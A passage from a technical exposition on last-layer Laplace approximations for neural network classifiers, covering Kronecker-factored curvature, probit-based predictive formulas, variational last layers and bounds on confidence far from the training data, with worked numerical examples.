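A related matrix, the empirical Fisher, does use the labels. It replaces $p(1-p)$ with $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. For a correctly classified example with $p=0.99$, this changes the factor from 0.0099 to 0.0001, so the empirical Fisher usually gives a wider Gaussian when the network fits its training data well. In experiments by Daxberger and colleagues, it was better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, while the Gauss-Newton matrix tended to do better on familiar data. On images unfamiliar to a CIFAR-10 network, their version with a full empirical Fisher had a mean confidence of 55.7%, compared with 69.0% for their default. The wider Gaussian lowered confidence but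 didn't separate familiar from unfamiliar images much better, with an AUROC of 92.4% compared with 92.2%.

### More than two classes

With $K$ classes and $d$ features, the last layer has $Kd$ weights, and the curvature is

$$H=\sum_i\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top\big)\otimes\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top.$$

Here $p_i$ is the vector of class probabilities, and the Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces each entry of the left matrix with that entry times the whole right matrix. For ten classes and 512 features, $H$ has 5,120 rows and fits easily in memory. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, it has 2,048,000 rows and $4.2\times10^{12}$ entries, which need 17 terabytes in single precision.

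The Kronecker-factored approximation averages the two sides separately. Let $G$ be the average of $\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top$ over the $N$ training examples, and $A$ the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$. Then

$$H\approx N\,G\otimes A.$$

For the same network, $G$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and $A$ is 2,048 by 2,048. Together they have 5.2 million entries and take up 21 megabytes.

The approximation replaces the average of a product with the product of averages, so it is exact only if the two factors are uncorrelated across the training set. It uses the same $A$ for every class, whereas in the exact matrix, how precisely the data determine a class's weights depends on the inputs where the network is unsure about that class. Daxberger and colleagues still found the approximation a good compromise between accuracy and speed, and much better than keeping only the diagonal of $H$. On a benchmark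 of realistic distribution shifts, they used the full matrix wherever the last layer was small enough, and Kronecker factors for a task with 62 classes.

The prior needs some care as well. The exact precision would be $N\,G\otimes A+\tau I$, which is no longer a Kronecker product. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore add a share of the prior to each factor:

$$\big(\sqrt N\,G+\sqrt\tau\,I\big)\otimes\big(\sqrt N\,A+\sqrt\tau\,I\big).$$

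Multiplying this out gives the exact expression plus two cross terms, which make the Gaussian too narrow. The error matters most in feature directions that no training input uses, because low confidence on unfamiliar inputs depends on the variance in these directions. The precision there should be just $\tau$. With $N=50{,}000$, $\tau=1$ and an eigenvalue of 0.01 in $G$, the precision comes out as 3.2 instead of 1, so the variance is less than a third of the correct value. An eigendecomposition of $G$ and $A$ avoids the problem, because the eigenvalues of $N\,G\otimes A$ are $N$ times the products of the factors' eigenvalues, and $\tau$ can be added to each of them exactly.

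The shortcut does make predictions quick to compute. If $U$ and $V$ are the inverses of the left and right factors, the logits of an input have covariance $(\phi^\top V\phi)\,U$, a single number times a fixed matrix. The pattern of uncertainty across classes is therefore the same for every input, and only its size varies.

### Averaging over a Gaussian logit

The formula in step 5 approximates the average of $\sigma(a)$ over a logit $a$ with mean $m$ and variance $v$. This average has no closed form, but the average of a very similar function, $\Phi(\lambda a)$, does. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, known as the probit function in this literature. At zero, $\sigma$ has slope $1/4$ and $\Phi(\lambda a)$ has slope $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the slopes agree when $\lambda=\sqrt{\pi/8}$.

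To average $\Phi(\lambda a)$, let $\varepsilon$ be a standard normal variable independent of $a$. For a given $a$, $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is the probability that $\varepsilon\le\lambda a$, so its average is the overall probability that $\varepsilon-\lambda a\le0$. This difference is Gaussian with mean $-\lambda m$ and variance $1+\lambda^2v$. Therefore

$$\mathbb E\,[\Phi(\lambda a)]=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda m}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2v}}\right)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right),$$

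where the last step turns $\Phi$ back into $\sigma$. Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen published this approximation in 1990, and MacKay used it for neural networks two years later.

The error is at most 0.018 for every mean and variance. The functions $\sigma(a)$ and $\Phi(\lambda a)$ never differ by more than 0.018, and $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is farther from one half on both sides of zero. Replacing $\sigma$ with $\Phi$ therefore pushes the average away from one half by at most 0.018, and changing back to $\sigma$ pulls it towards one half by at most the same amount. These two errors have opposite signs, so their sum is no larger than the larger of the two.

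The formula is accurate enough for telling a confidence near 0.6 from one near 1, but less suited to estimating small error probabilities. For a logit with mean 6 and variance 4, it gives a confidence of 0.977, while numerical integration gives 0.986. These correspond to error probabilities of 2.3% and 1.4%.

### Why the two-class decision boundary stays put

The denominator $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$ is finite and at least one, so the corrected logit $m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$ has the same sign as $m$ and is zero exactly when $m$ is zero. The predicted class depends only on this sign, so the Laplace approximation and the MAP estimate predict the same class for every input and have the same accuracy. The corrected logit is also never larger than $m$ in absolute value, so the correction can't raise confidence. Kristiadi and colleagues contrast this with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages over randomly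 disabled units and can shift the decision boundary.

The guarantee holds only for decisions made at a probability of one half. Suppose a clinic refers every patient whose estimated probability of disease exceeds 0.1. A patient with a logit of −3 has a MAP probability of 0.05, so the clinic does not refer them. If the logit's variance is 10, the corrected probability is 0.21, and the clinic refers the patient. The correction can also change how inputs rank by confidence, so it can improve the AUROC of a two-class network, which temperature scaling cannot do.

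### Predicting with several classes

The usual extension to $K$ classes comes from a thesis by Mark Gibbs in the late 1990s. It shrinks each logit's mean $\mu_i$ according to its own variance $\Sigma_{ii}$ and applies the softmax to the results:

$$p_i\approx\frac{e^{\tau_i}}{\sum_je^{\tau_j}},\qquad \tau_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt{1+\pi\Sigma_{ii}/8}}.$$

(Here $\tau_i$ is a corrected logit and has nothing to do with the prior precision $\tau$.)

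The formula preserves the order of the classes if every logit has the same variance, but otherwise it can change the predicted class. With means (2, 1) and variances (10, 0), the corrected logits are about (0.90, 1), so the formula predicts the second class, with a probability of 0.52. This error comes from the approximation, because the first logit minus the second has mean 1 and variance 10, and the exact average of the logistic function over that difference gives the first class a probability of 0.61.

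The formula goes wrong because softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, while the formula shrinks each logit towards zero separately. Adding 10 to both mean logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but the corrected logits become 5.4 and 11, and the formula gives the second class a probability of 0.996. The formula also leaves out correlations between logits. If two logits always rise and fall together, their variance has no effect on the true prediction, but the formula still shrinks both.

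*laplax*, a software package that Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, describe, includes a version based on differences:

$$p_i\approx\left(1+\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu_i-\mu_k}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}(\Sigma_{ii}+\Sigma_{kk}-2\Sigma_{ik})}}\right)\right)^{-1}.$$

The results need rescaling to add up to one. With two classes, this gives exactly the formula of step 5, so the decision boundary doesn't move, but it may move with three or more.

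Even exact averaging can change the predicted class when there are three classes. For example, if the logits have means (0.1, 0, 0) and variances (0, 100, 0), the MAP estimate slightly favours the first class. But the second logit is far above the others almost half the time, so the second class has an average probability of 0.47, against 0.28 for the first. Neither closed formula reproduces this change. The table gives the probability of the class with the uncertain logit in both examples.

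| Method | Two classes: means (2, 1), variances (10, 0) | Three classes: means (0.1, 0, 0), variances (0, 100, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Exact average | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Multi-class probit formula | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Formula based on differences | 0.61 | 0.33 |

These variances are extreme, and all the methods agree when the variances are small. If accuracy must not change, a practitioner can keep the class that the MAP estimate predicts and use the averaged probabilities only to judge how much to trust that prediction.

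Monte Carlo sampling approaches the exact average for any number of classes. It draws logit vectors from their Gaussian, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. The standard error of a probability is at most $0.5/\sqrt S$ for $S$ samples, or 0.05 for the 100 samples that Kristiadi and colleagues used. Sampling is seldom worthwhile for two classes, because it can take almost 800 samples to get the standard error below 0.018, the worst error of the closed formula.

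Sampling takes fairly little compute because it involves only the logits and doesn't repeat the pass through the network. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) report in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* that drawing 1,000 logit vectors adds about 7% to the time a ResNet-50 needs for a prediction. In general, sampling also requires decomposing each input's logit covariance, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of classes. When the covariance is $(\phi^\top V\phi)\,U$, one decomposition of $U$ works for all inputs.

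Daxberger and colleagues compared the options on image classifiers and recommend the probit formula for the last layer, based on both accuracy and computation. Sampling was sometimes better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A third option, the Laplace bridge, turns the Gaussian over logits into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. It takes as much computation as the probit formula but usually did worse in their experiments, and Mucsányi and colleagues also found it far less accurate than sampling. Weber and colleagues, however, write that it often gives the best-calibrated probabilities when variances are large. Their implementation rescales the means and variances first, which may explain part of the disagreement.

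### Replacing the softmax

Mucsányi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the softmax. One way to get a closed formula is to average its numerator and denominator separately. The average of $e^a$ over a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$ is exactly $e^{m+v/2}$, so class $i$ receives a probability proportional to $e^{\mu_i+\Sigma_{ii}/2}$. This would work very badly far from the data, because it raises the probability of uncertain classes. In the two-class example from the table, it gives the uncertain class a probability of 0.998.

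They therefore replace the exponential with a function that stays between 0 and 1, either $\Phi$ or the logistic function. With $\Phi$ the separate averages are exact, and the prediction becomes

$$p_i\approx\frac{\Phi\big(\mu_i/\sqrt{1+\Sigma_{ii}}\big)}{\sum_j\Phi\big(\mu_j/\sqrt{1+\Sigma_{jj}}\big)}.$$

With the logistic function, each average is computed using the probit approximation. Mucsányi and colleagues also bound the error of the logistic version. The bound has two parts. One comes from the probit approximation and does not grow with the number of classes. The other shrinks as the sum in the denominator becomes less variable. They assume that the logits' means and variances stay within fixed limits, so the bound does not cover inputs that move ever farther from the training data.

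On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the closed formula for the logistic version had an expected calibration error of 0.010, compared with 0.015 for 1,000 Monte Carlo samples from the same model. For the version with $\Phi$, both errors were between 0.011 and 0.012. The formula can't compute the average more accurately than the sampling it approximates, so its lower calibration error in the logistic version must come from an approximation error that happened to move confidence closer to accuracy.

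The main drawback is that the network must be trained for the new output function. For ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues started from a softmax network and trained each version for another 50 epochs. Anyone who wants to keep an existing softmax classifier unchanged must still choose between sampling and one of the softmax approximations.

### Software

The laplace library for PyTorch carries out the whole procedure in a few lines of code. By default, as Daxberger and colleagues described it in 2021, it restricts the Gaussian to the last layer, approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix with Kronecker factors, and uses the probit formula for classification, in its multi-class form if necessary. Users can instead choose a full or diagonal matrix, and can predict by sampling or with the Laplace bridge. For a network with few classes, the full matrix is worth requesting because it avoids the errors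 of the Kronecker factors. Users tune the prior precision in a separate call after fitting, with or without validation data.

The laplax package does the same for JAX, another framework for numerical computing, but leaves more choices to the user. It has no special mode for the last layer and treats every parameter the user passes to it as uncertain, so a last-layer approximation requires a model function that takes only the last layer's weights as parameters and keeps the rest constant.

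The version of laplax that Weber and colleagues presented in July 2025 supported full, diagonal and low-rank curvature, but not yet Kronecker factors. The low-rank option keeps the directions with the largest curvature and gives all others the prior variance, which makes the Gaussian too wide in those other directions. Adding the prior to each Kronecker factor has the opposite effect and makes the Gaussian too narrow.

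### Variational last layers

The Laplace approximation takes the features and the centre of the Gaussian from ordinary training. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, instead learn the Gaussian together with the network. Each class $k$ has a mean weight vector $\bar w_k$ and a covariance $S_k$, and training adjusts both by gradient ascent. Leaving out an optional noise term and the weight decay on the earlier layers, the objective is

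$$\frac1N\sum_i\left[\bar w_{y_i}^\top\phi_i-\log\sum_k\exp\!\Big(\bar w_k^\top\phi_i+\tfrac12\phi_i^\top S_k\phi_i\Big)\right]-\frac1N\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $\phi_i$ is short for $\phi(x_i)$, and the last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned Gaussian $q$ has moved from the prior $p$.

The first part is the usual log-likelihood with half the logit's variance added inside the exponential, which again comes from averaging $e^a$. In a prediction, this term would raise the probabilities of classes with uncertain logits, but here any variance at a training input lowers the objective. The covariance therefore shrinks in the directions that the training features occupy, while the divergence keeps it close to the prior elsewhere. The objective is a lower bound on the log of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged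 over the prior, and it can be computed without sampling. But the bound isn't tight, so the Gaussian that maximises it is not the best possible one.

Joint training lets the features adapt to the uncertainty in the last layer, which a correction after training cannot do. But the mean weights are no longer a MAP estimate, so the predicted classes can differ from those of an ordinarily trained network. Harrison and colleagues also describe a version that fits only the last layer, which suits existing networks. Memory can be a problem with many classes. A separate dense covariance for each of 1,000 classes with 2,048 features takes 4.2 billion numbers, about 800 times as many as the two Kronecker factors.

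In *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026) reduce this to one covariance for all classes. During fitting, they replace the softmax with a separate yes-or-no probit model for each class. Every training example then adds $\phi\phi^\top$ to each class's precision matrix, without the factor $p(1-p)$, so the matrix is the same for all classes. The updates have a closed form, so the last layer needs no gradient steps.

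Repeated passes over the data would make this precision grow without limit and shrink the Gaussian to a point. To prevent that, Marković and colleagues add a little variance before each batch, as if the correct weights drifted slightly over time. This keeps the variance above a minimum, but the size of the assumed drift is another parameter to choose.

They tested the method on features from DINOv3, a family of image models trained without labels. With the largest model, the method had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on all five tasks, ahead of variational last layers and ordinary training with temperature scaling. With the smallest model, it led on two of the five. In out-of-distribution tests with the largest model, they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. At that threshold, the better of the two alternatives let through 1.4 to 3.2 times as many unfamiliar images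 as the method did. Their comparison did not include a Laplace approximation fitted after training, so it doesn't show whether that simpler method would have done as well on the same features.

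## Working out the confidence far from the data

With a last-layer Laplace approximation, the confidence of a two-class ReLU network approaches a limit below 100% as an input moves away from the data. The limit depends on the direction the input moves, and a practitioner can calculate it from the fitted Gaussian. It can be as low as 50%, or so close to 100% that the correction makes no practical difference.

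### The last-layer theorem and its proof

Kristiadi and colleagues consider a classifier with logit $w^\top\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed ReLU network and $w$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. In a Laplace approximation, $\mu$ is the MAP estimate. Their proof starts from the same fact as the theorem of Hein and colleagues: beyond some value of $\delta$, the points $\delta x$ stay in a single linear region. In that region the features are an affine function of $\delta$,

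$$\phi(\delta x)=\delta u+c,$$

where $u$ contains the rate at which each feature grows along the ray and $c$ is a constant vector. The logit then has mean $\delta\mu^\top u+\mu^\top c$ and variance $(\delta u+c)^\top\Sigma(\delta u+c)$. For large $\delta$ the variance is close to $\delta^2u^\top\Sigma u$, so the standard deviation grows linearly, just like the mean. The probit approximation gives the corrected logit

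$$z(\delta x)=\frac{\delta\mu^\top u+\mu^\top c}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}(\delta u+c)^\top\Sigma(\delta u+c)}}.$$

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $\delta$ makes the 1 and every term with $c$ vanish as $\delta$ grows. Therefore

$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty}|z(\delta x)|=\frac{|\mu^\top u|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,u^\top\Sigma u}},$$

and the logistic function of this number is the far-away limit. In an ordinary network $\Sigma$ is zero, so the denominator of $z$ stays at one while the numerator grows without bound.

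The formula requires $u\neq0$. If $u=0$, the features stop changing at some point along the ray, so the confidence does too. A bias in the last layer does not affect the limit when $u\neq 0$, because its feature is always one and so has a growth rate of zero.

One can find $u$ numerically by computing the features at two large values of $\delta$ and dividing their difference by the difference in $\delta$. Repeating this with a third value shows whether the ray has reached its final region. If the feature network has no biases, multiplying the input by $\delta$ multiplies every feature by $\delta$, so $u$ is $\phi(x)$. The corrected logit is then within 1% of its limit once the logit's standard deviation reaches about 11.

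Kristiadi and colleagues also proved a similar theorem for a Gaussian over all of the network's weights, which relies on linearisation.

### A bound that applies to every input

The exact limit is different for every direction. To obtain a single number for the whole network, Kristiadi and colleagues use two inequalities. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $|\mu^\top u|\le\|\mu\|\,\|u\|$, and the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance gives $u^\top\Sigma u\ge\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)\|u\|^2$. The length of $u$ cancels, which leaves

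$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty}\sigma(|z(\delta x)|)\le\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right).$$

The same inequalities hold for any feature vector, because the additional 1 under the square root only makes $z$ smaller, so the bound also applies to the training examples. If the corrected network is 99% confident on some training example, the bound must be above 99%. The bound therefore can't show that confidence is lower far from the data than close to it. Showing that requires the exact limit for a given direction.

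The bound is also loose. A far-away limit can reach it only if $u$ and $\mu$ are parallel and point in the direction where the Gaussian is narrowest. ReLU features are never negative, but the last-layer weights of a two-class network usually have both signs, so $u$ is rarely parallel to $\mu$. Replacing $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}$ with $\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}$ gives a tighter bound with almost no extra computation, since the fitting procedure already computes $\Sigma^{-1}$ before inverting it.

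More training data push the bound towards one. With prior precision $\tau$, the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is $1/(\tau+\lambda_{\max}(H))$, where $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the curvature $H$ from the data. Since $H$ is a sum over training examples, $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ usually grows with the size of the dataset, which makes the Gaussian narrower.

For a very large prior variance, Kristiadi and colleagues give a bound that appears to imply that more curvature lowers confidence. In the denominator of the printed formula, $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ multiplies the squared length of the features. It should divide the squared length, because $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ tends to $1/\lambda_{\max}(H)$, as they note in their proof.

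### The limit as the probability of a slope

We can interpret the far-away limit without the probit approximation. Suppose we draw one weight vector $w$ from the Gaussian. The network with these weights is an ordinary ReLU network, so along the ray its probability of class 1 tends to 1 if the slope of its logit, $w^\top u$, is positive, and to 0 if the slope is negative. Averaged over all draws, the far-away probability of class 1 is therefore the probability that the slope is positive.

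The slope is Gaussian with mean $\mu^\top u$ and variance $u^\top\Sigma u$. Let $r$ be the absolute value of its mean divided by its standard deviation. The confidence far from the data is then exactly $\Phi(r)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The theorem's formula gives $\sigma(\sqrt{8/\pi}\,r)$ instead, or about $\sigma(1.6r)$.

| Mean slope divided by its standard deviation ($r$) | Exact far-away confidence | Probit approximation |
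|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 59.8% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 83.1% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 96.1% |
| 3 | 99.87% | 99.17% |
| 5 | 99.99997% | 99.97% |

The two columns are close, but at $r=5$ the approximation overstates the probability of the other class by a factor of about 1,200.

The same argument applies to non-Gaussian distributions and to distributions over more than the last layer. For any distribution over the weights of a ReLU network, the predicted probability of a class far from the data approaches the probability that its logit grows fastest, provided that exact ties have probability zero. For an ensemble of separately trained networks, this is the share of networks in which that class's logit grows fastest.

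In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) suspected from experiments on a two-dimensional toy dataset that the level at which an ensemble's uncertainty settles depends on how much its networks disagree, but they left the question open. The slope argument confirms their suspicion.

A last-layer Laplace approximation therefore resembles an ensemble of infinitely many networks that all share the same features. Its advantage over an ensemble of five networks is that a Gaussian always gives some probability to slopes of either sign, so the networks never all predict the same class far from the data.

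This advantage can disappear if predictions come from Monte Carlo sampling. With 100 sampled weight vectors, the prediction is an average over 100 networks. At $r=3$ the exact limit is 99.87%, but there is an 87% chance that all 100 sampled slopes have the same sign, in which case the reported confidence tends to one. The theorem applies only to the closed formula and the slope argument only to the exact average, so neither guarantees a limit below one for a finite number of samples.

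The limiting confidence depends on how certain the sign of the logit's slope is, not on distance from the data. If the training examples determine that sign, nearly all plausible networks extend the same trend indefinitely, even though no example shows whether the trend continues beyond the data.

### More than two classes

Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, extended the bound to any number of classes. Let $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ be the mean and covariance of the last-layer weights for class $i$, and define

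$$b_i=\frac{\|\mu_i\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_i)}}.$$

If $k$ is the predicted class, its far-away probability is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\neq k}e^{-(b_i+b_k)}}.$$

The proof uses the multi-class probit formula. By the same inequalities as before, the corrected logit for class $i$ lies between $-b_i$ and $b_i$. The corrected logit for class $k$ can therefore exceed that for class $i$ by at most $b_i+b_k$, and substituting these maximum differences into the softmax gives the bound. With ten classes, the bound is 86% if every $b_i$ is 2 and 99.96% if every $b_i$ is 5. For $K$ classes, it falls to $1/K$ as the smallest variances grow without limit and rises to one as they shrink to zero.

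Eschenhagen and colleagues assume a network without biases, but the bound doesn't need this assumption because the inequality for each corrected logit holds for every feature vector. A more serious limitation is that the bound relies on the multi-class probit formula. For example, suppose the logits of 1,000 classes have independent Gaussian slopes with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean slope is 3 for one class and 0 for all others. Far from the data, the probit formula gives the first class a probability of 11%. The exact average is about 41%, which is the probability that this class has the largest slope.

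The bound can have the same error. If each class's weights have the same variance in every direction and $u$ is parallel to $\mu_1$, the bound in this example is also 11%. Predicting by sampling would then give a confidence almost four times as high as the supposed maximum. The multi-class bound thus holds for the output of the probit formula, but not always for the Bayesian average that the formula approximates. With two classes the problem is minor, because the probit approximation is much more accurate.

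Eschenhagen and colleagues also studied mixtures, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, each with its own last-layer Gaussian. Their bound on a mixture's confidence is the weighted average of its members' bounds. It is calculated as if all the networks predicted the same class, so it can be much higher than the actual confidence when they disagree. For example, if two equally weighted networks each have 99% confidence far from the data but choose opposite classes, the mixture's confidence is 50%, while the bound is at least 99%.

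### A worked example

Consider a classifier with no biases, a single input $x$, and two features, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. The training set has 50 examples at $x=1$ with label 1 and 50 examples at $x=-1$ with label 0. By symmetry, the MAP weights are $w$ and $-w$ for some positive $w$. Each weight affects only one group of examples, so we can treat the weights separately.

The MAP estimate balances the data against the prior and solves

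$$50\,(1-\sigma(w))=\tau w.$$

For $\tau=1$ the solution is $w=2.82$. The curvature from the data is $50\,\sigma(w)(1-\sigma(w))=2.66$. Adding the prior precision and inverting gives a variance of $1/3.66=0.273$.

At the training input $x=1$ the logit has mean 2.82 and variance 0.273. The correction lowers the confidence only slightly, from 94.4% to

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{2.82}{\sqrt{1+0.393\times0.273}}\right)=93.6\%.$$

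At $x=\delta$ the mean is $2.82\,\delta$ and the variance is $0.273\,\delta^2$. The far-away limit is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{2.82}{\sqrt{0.393\times0.273}}\right)=\sigma(8.6)=99.98\%.$$

The mean slope is 5.4 standard deviations above zero, so the exact limit is even higher, within $4\times10^{-8}$ of one. The theorem holds in this example, but the network's confidence is still close to one for inputs far from all the training data.

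A weaker prior makes the Gaussian wider. The table compares $\tau=1$ with $\tau=0.0001$.

| | Prior precision 1 | Prior precision 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| MAP weight | 2.82 | 10.7 |
| Posterior variance | 0.273 | 851 |
| MAP confidence at $x=1$ | 94.4% | 99.998% |
| Laplace confidence at $x=1$ | 93.6% | 64% |
| Laplace confidence far away | 99.98% | 64% |

With the weaker prior, confidence is much lower far from the data. But confidence is now also 64% on training examples that the network classifies perfectly, so it no longer distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

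This low confidence comes from an error in the Gaussian approximation. The Gaussian for $w$ has a mean of 10.7 and a standard deviation of 29, so 36% of it lies below zero, where the network misclassifies all 50 examples at $x=1$. The exact posterior, which is skewed because the classes are perfectly separable, gives negative weights a probability below $10^{-18}$. Averaging over the exact posterior would give a confidence of 99.98% at $x=1$ and almost exactly 100% far away. In this example, a more accurate Bayesian calculation would make the overconfidence far from the data worse.

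### Features that the training data leave unconstrained

The correction is more useful when moving away from the data activates features that were inactive on the training data. Suppose we add a third feature, $3\max(0,x-2)$, to the example and keep $\tau=1$. This feature is zero for every training example, so its weight keeps its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1.

For $x$ above 2, the features are $(x,\,0,\,3x-6)$, and their growth rates are $u=(1,0,3)$. The mean slope is still 2.82 because the new weight has a mean of zero. But the variance of the slope rises from 0.273 to $0.273+3^2\times1=9.27$, and the far-away limit falls to

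$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{2.82}{\sqrt{0.393\times9.27}}\right)=81\%.$$

The confidence has an exact limit of 82%. It first rises from 93.6% at $x=1$ to 99.1% at $x=2$, where the third feature is still inactive, then falls to 97.4% at $x=3$ and 86% at $x=10$. To bring the limit down to 60%, the third feature would have to grow about 11 times as fast as the first.

The general bound is 99.9995% with or without the new feature, because the feature changes neither the length of $\mu$ nor the smallest variance. The smallest variance is in the direction that the data determine best, but the reduction in confidence comes from the directions that they determine worst.

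In a real network, an unconstrained direction can be a combination of features as well as a single silent feature. If two features are always equal on the training data, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior variance, so the logit is uncertain for an input that activates only one of the features. But if a distant input activates the same features in the same proportions as the training examples, the data determine the slope of its logit, and the limiting confidence will be close to one.

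These quantities can also help diagnose a disappointing result. When their method worked less well on ten-class MNIST, Kristiadi and colleagues suspected that the eigenvalues of the covariance were too small. Computing $u^\top\Sigma u$ for several distant inputs would check this more directly, because a small eigenvalue affects only inputs whose features point along its eigenvector.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis, takes this idea to its extreme. It proposes a Gaussian with a variance of one in weight directions that leave the training predictions unchanged to first order, and zero in all others. The thesis applies this rule to whole networks, but applying it to the last layer in the example is easy and would give the third weight a variance of 1 and the other two a variance of 0. The far-away limit would then be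 82% for an input with $u=(1,0,3)$, almost the same as before, and exactly 100% for an input with $u=(1,0,0)$.

Such a Gaussian doesn't satisfy the conditions of the last-layer theorem, which requires positive variance in every direction. Yet the thesis reports state-of-the-art calibration and out-of-distribution detection for large models. A posterior can therefore be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs without meeting the condition that keeps the limiting confidence below one.

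### Why a limit below one does not imply calibration

In their abstract, Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that being "a bit Bayesian" is a sufficient condition for "a calibrated uncertainty" on a ReLU network. The theorem doesn't support this in the usual sense of calibration. It proves only that the confidence far from the data approaches a limit below 100%, and a limit of either 50% or 99.98% would satisfy that.

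Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't require the Gaussian to be a posterior, so it need not reflect the data. They tested a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Confidence far from the data again settled below one, but the predictions near the data lacked structure. Simply replacing every two-class probability $p$ with $0.998p+0.001$ also keeps the confidence at or below 99.9% everywhere, without measuring uncertainty.

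The second part of the theorem makes the gap clearer. If the feature network has no biases, the corrected logit along a ray is

$$|z(\delta x)|=\frac{\delta\,|\mu^\top\phi(x)|}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\delta^2\,\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)}},$$

which increases with $\delta$ unless the mean logit is zero. Kristiadi and colleagues use this to show that confidence at a finite distance never exceeds the limit. But it also means that confidence rises along every ray, so a training image multiplied by 100 receives higher confidence than the image itself. No choice of prior variance can reverse this in a network without biases. In their experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues found that confidence fell as they scaled up test images, which is possible only because the features of those networks included biases or similar offsets.

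Good calibration on the training distribution doesn't prevent overconfidence far from the data either. Suppose the first version of the worked example, with only two features, has 5,000 examples at each of the two inputs instead of 50, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With $\tau=1$, the MAP weight is 2.19 and its variance is 0.0022. At $x=1$ the confidence is 90%, which matches the frequency of the correct label. Far away, it is within $10^{-32}$ of one. Even if the labels there followed the same pattern, with the same error rate, the correct confidence would be only 90%. The additional data reduced the uncertainty about the sign of the slope, which made the network more overconfident far from the data.

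The right confidence far from the data depends on which labels occur there, so mathematics alone can't determine it. If every large positive input had label 1, a confidence of 99.98% would be slightly too low and 50% much too low. Researchers usually treat chance level as the ideal because the training data provide no evidence about inputs this far away. This is a reasonable standard for a safety mechanism, but it is an assumption about how to act without evidence, and measured frequencies don't confirm it.

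Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) qualified their result later the same year in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose, that the limit is not necessarily at chance level, and that Bayesian ReLU networks can still be overconfident far from the data. They trace this to the proof, where the mean grows linearly and the variance quadratically, so their effects cancel. To fix this, they add a source of variance that grows with the cube of the distance.

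Recent papers also describe the 2020 theorem more cautiously than its abstract does. Gillis and Trappenberg write that the last-layer treatment measurably reduces overconfidence. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, cite the theorem as evidence that a last-layer approximation has desirable benefits. Both descriptions could be true even if confidence remained high far from the data.

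An experiment with other methods shows that the distinction matters in practice. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compares several binary classifiers and finds that all of its fully connected ReLU models gave extreme probabilities on out-of-distribution data. Nonparametric Bayesian models, such as a Gaussian process classifier, gave probabilities around 0.5. The Gaussian process was also more uncertain when it had few training examples, whereas the ReLU models had little or no uncertainty however many examples they had. The paper suggests that the extreme probabilities may result from using ReLU networks for approximate inference. The slope argument would explain them if nearly all the networks in each average agreed on the class.

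## Choosing the prior variance

A last-layer Laplace approximation requires a prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, or equivalently a prior precision $\tau=1/\sigma_0^2$, which largely determines how strongly the method corrects overconfidence. A very small prior variance leaves the network's confidence unchanged. A large one can bring confidence on unfamiliar inputs close to chance, but usually lowers it on familiar inputs too.

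### What the prior variance changes

Suppose the weights stay at the MAP estimate and only the covariance changes. If $\lambda_i$ and $q_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the curvature $H$, the logit of an input with features $\phi$ has variance

$$v=\sum_i\frac{(q_i^\top\phi)^2}{\lambda_i+\tau}.$$

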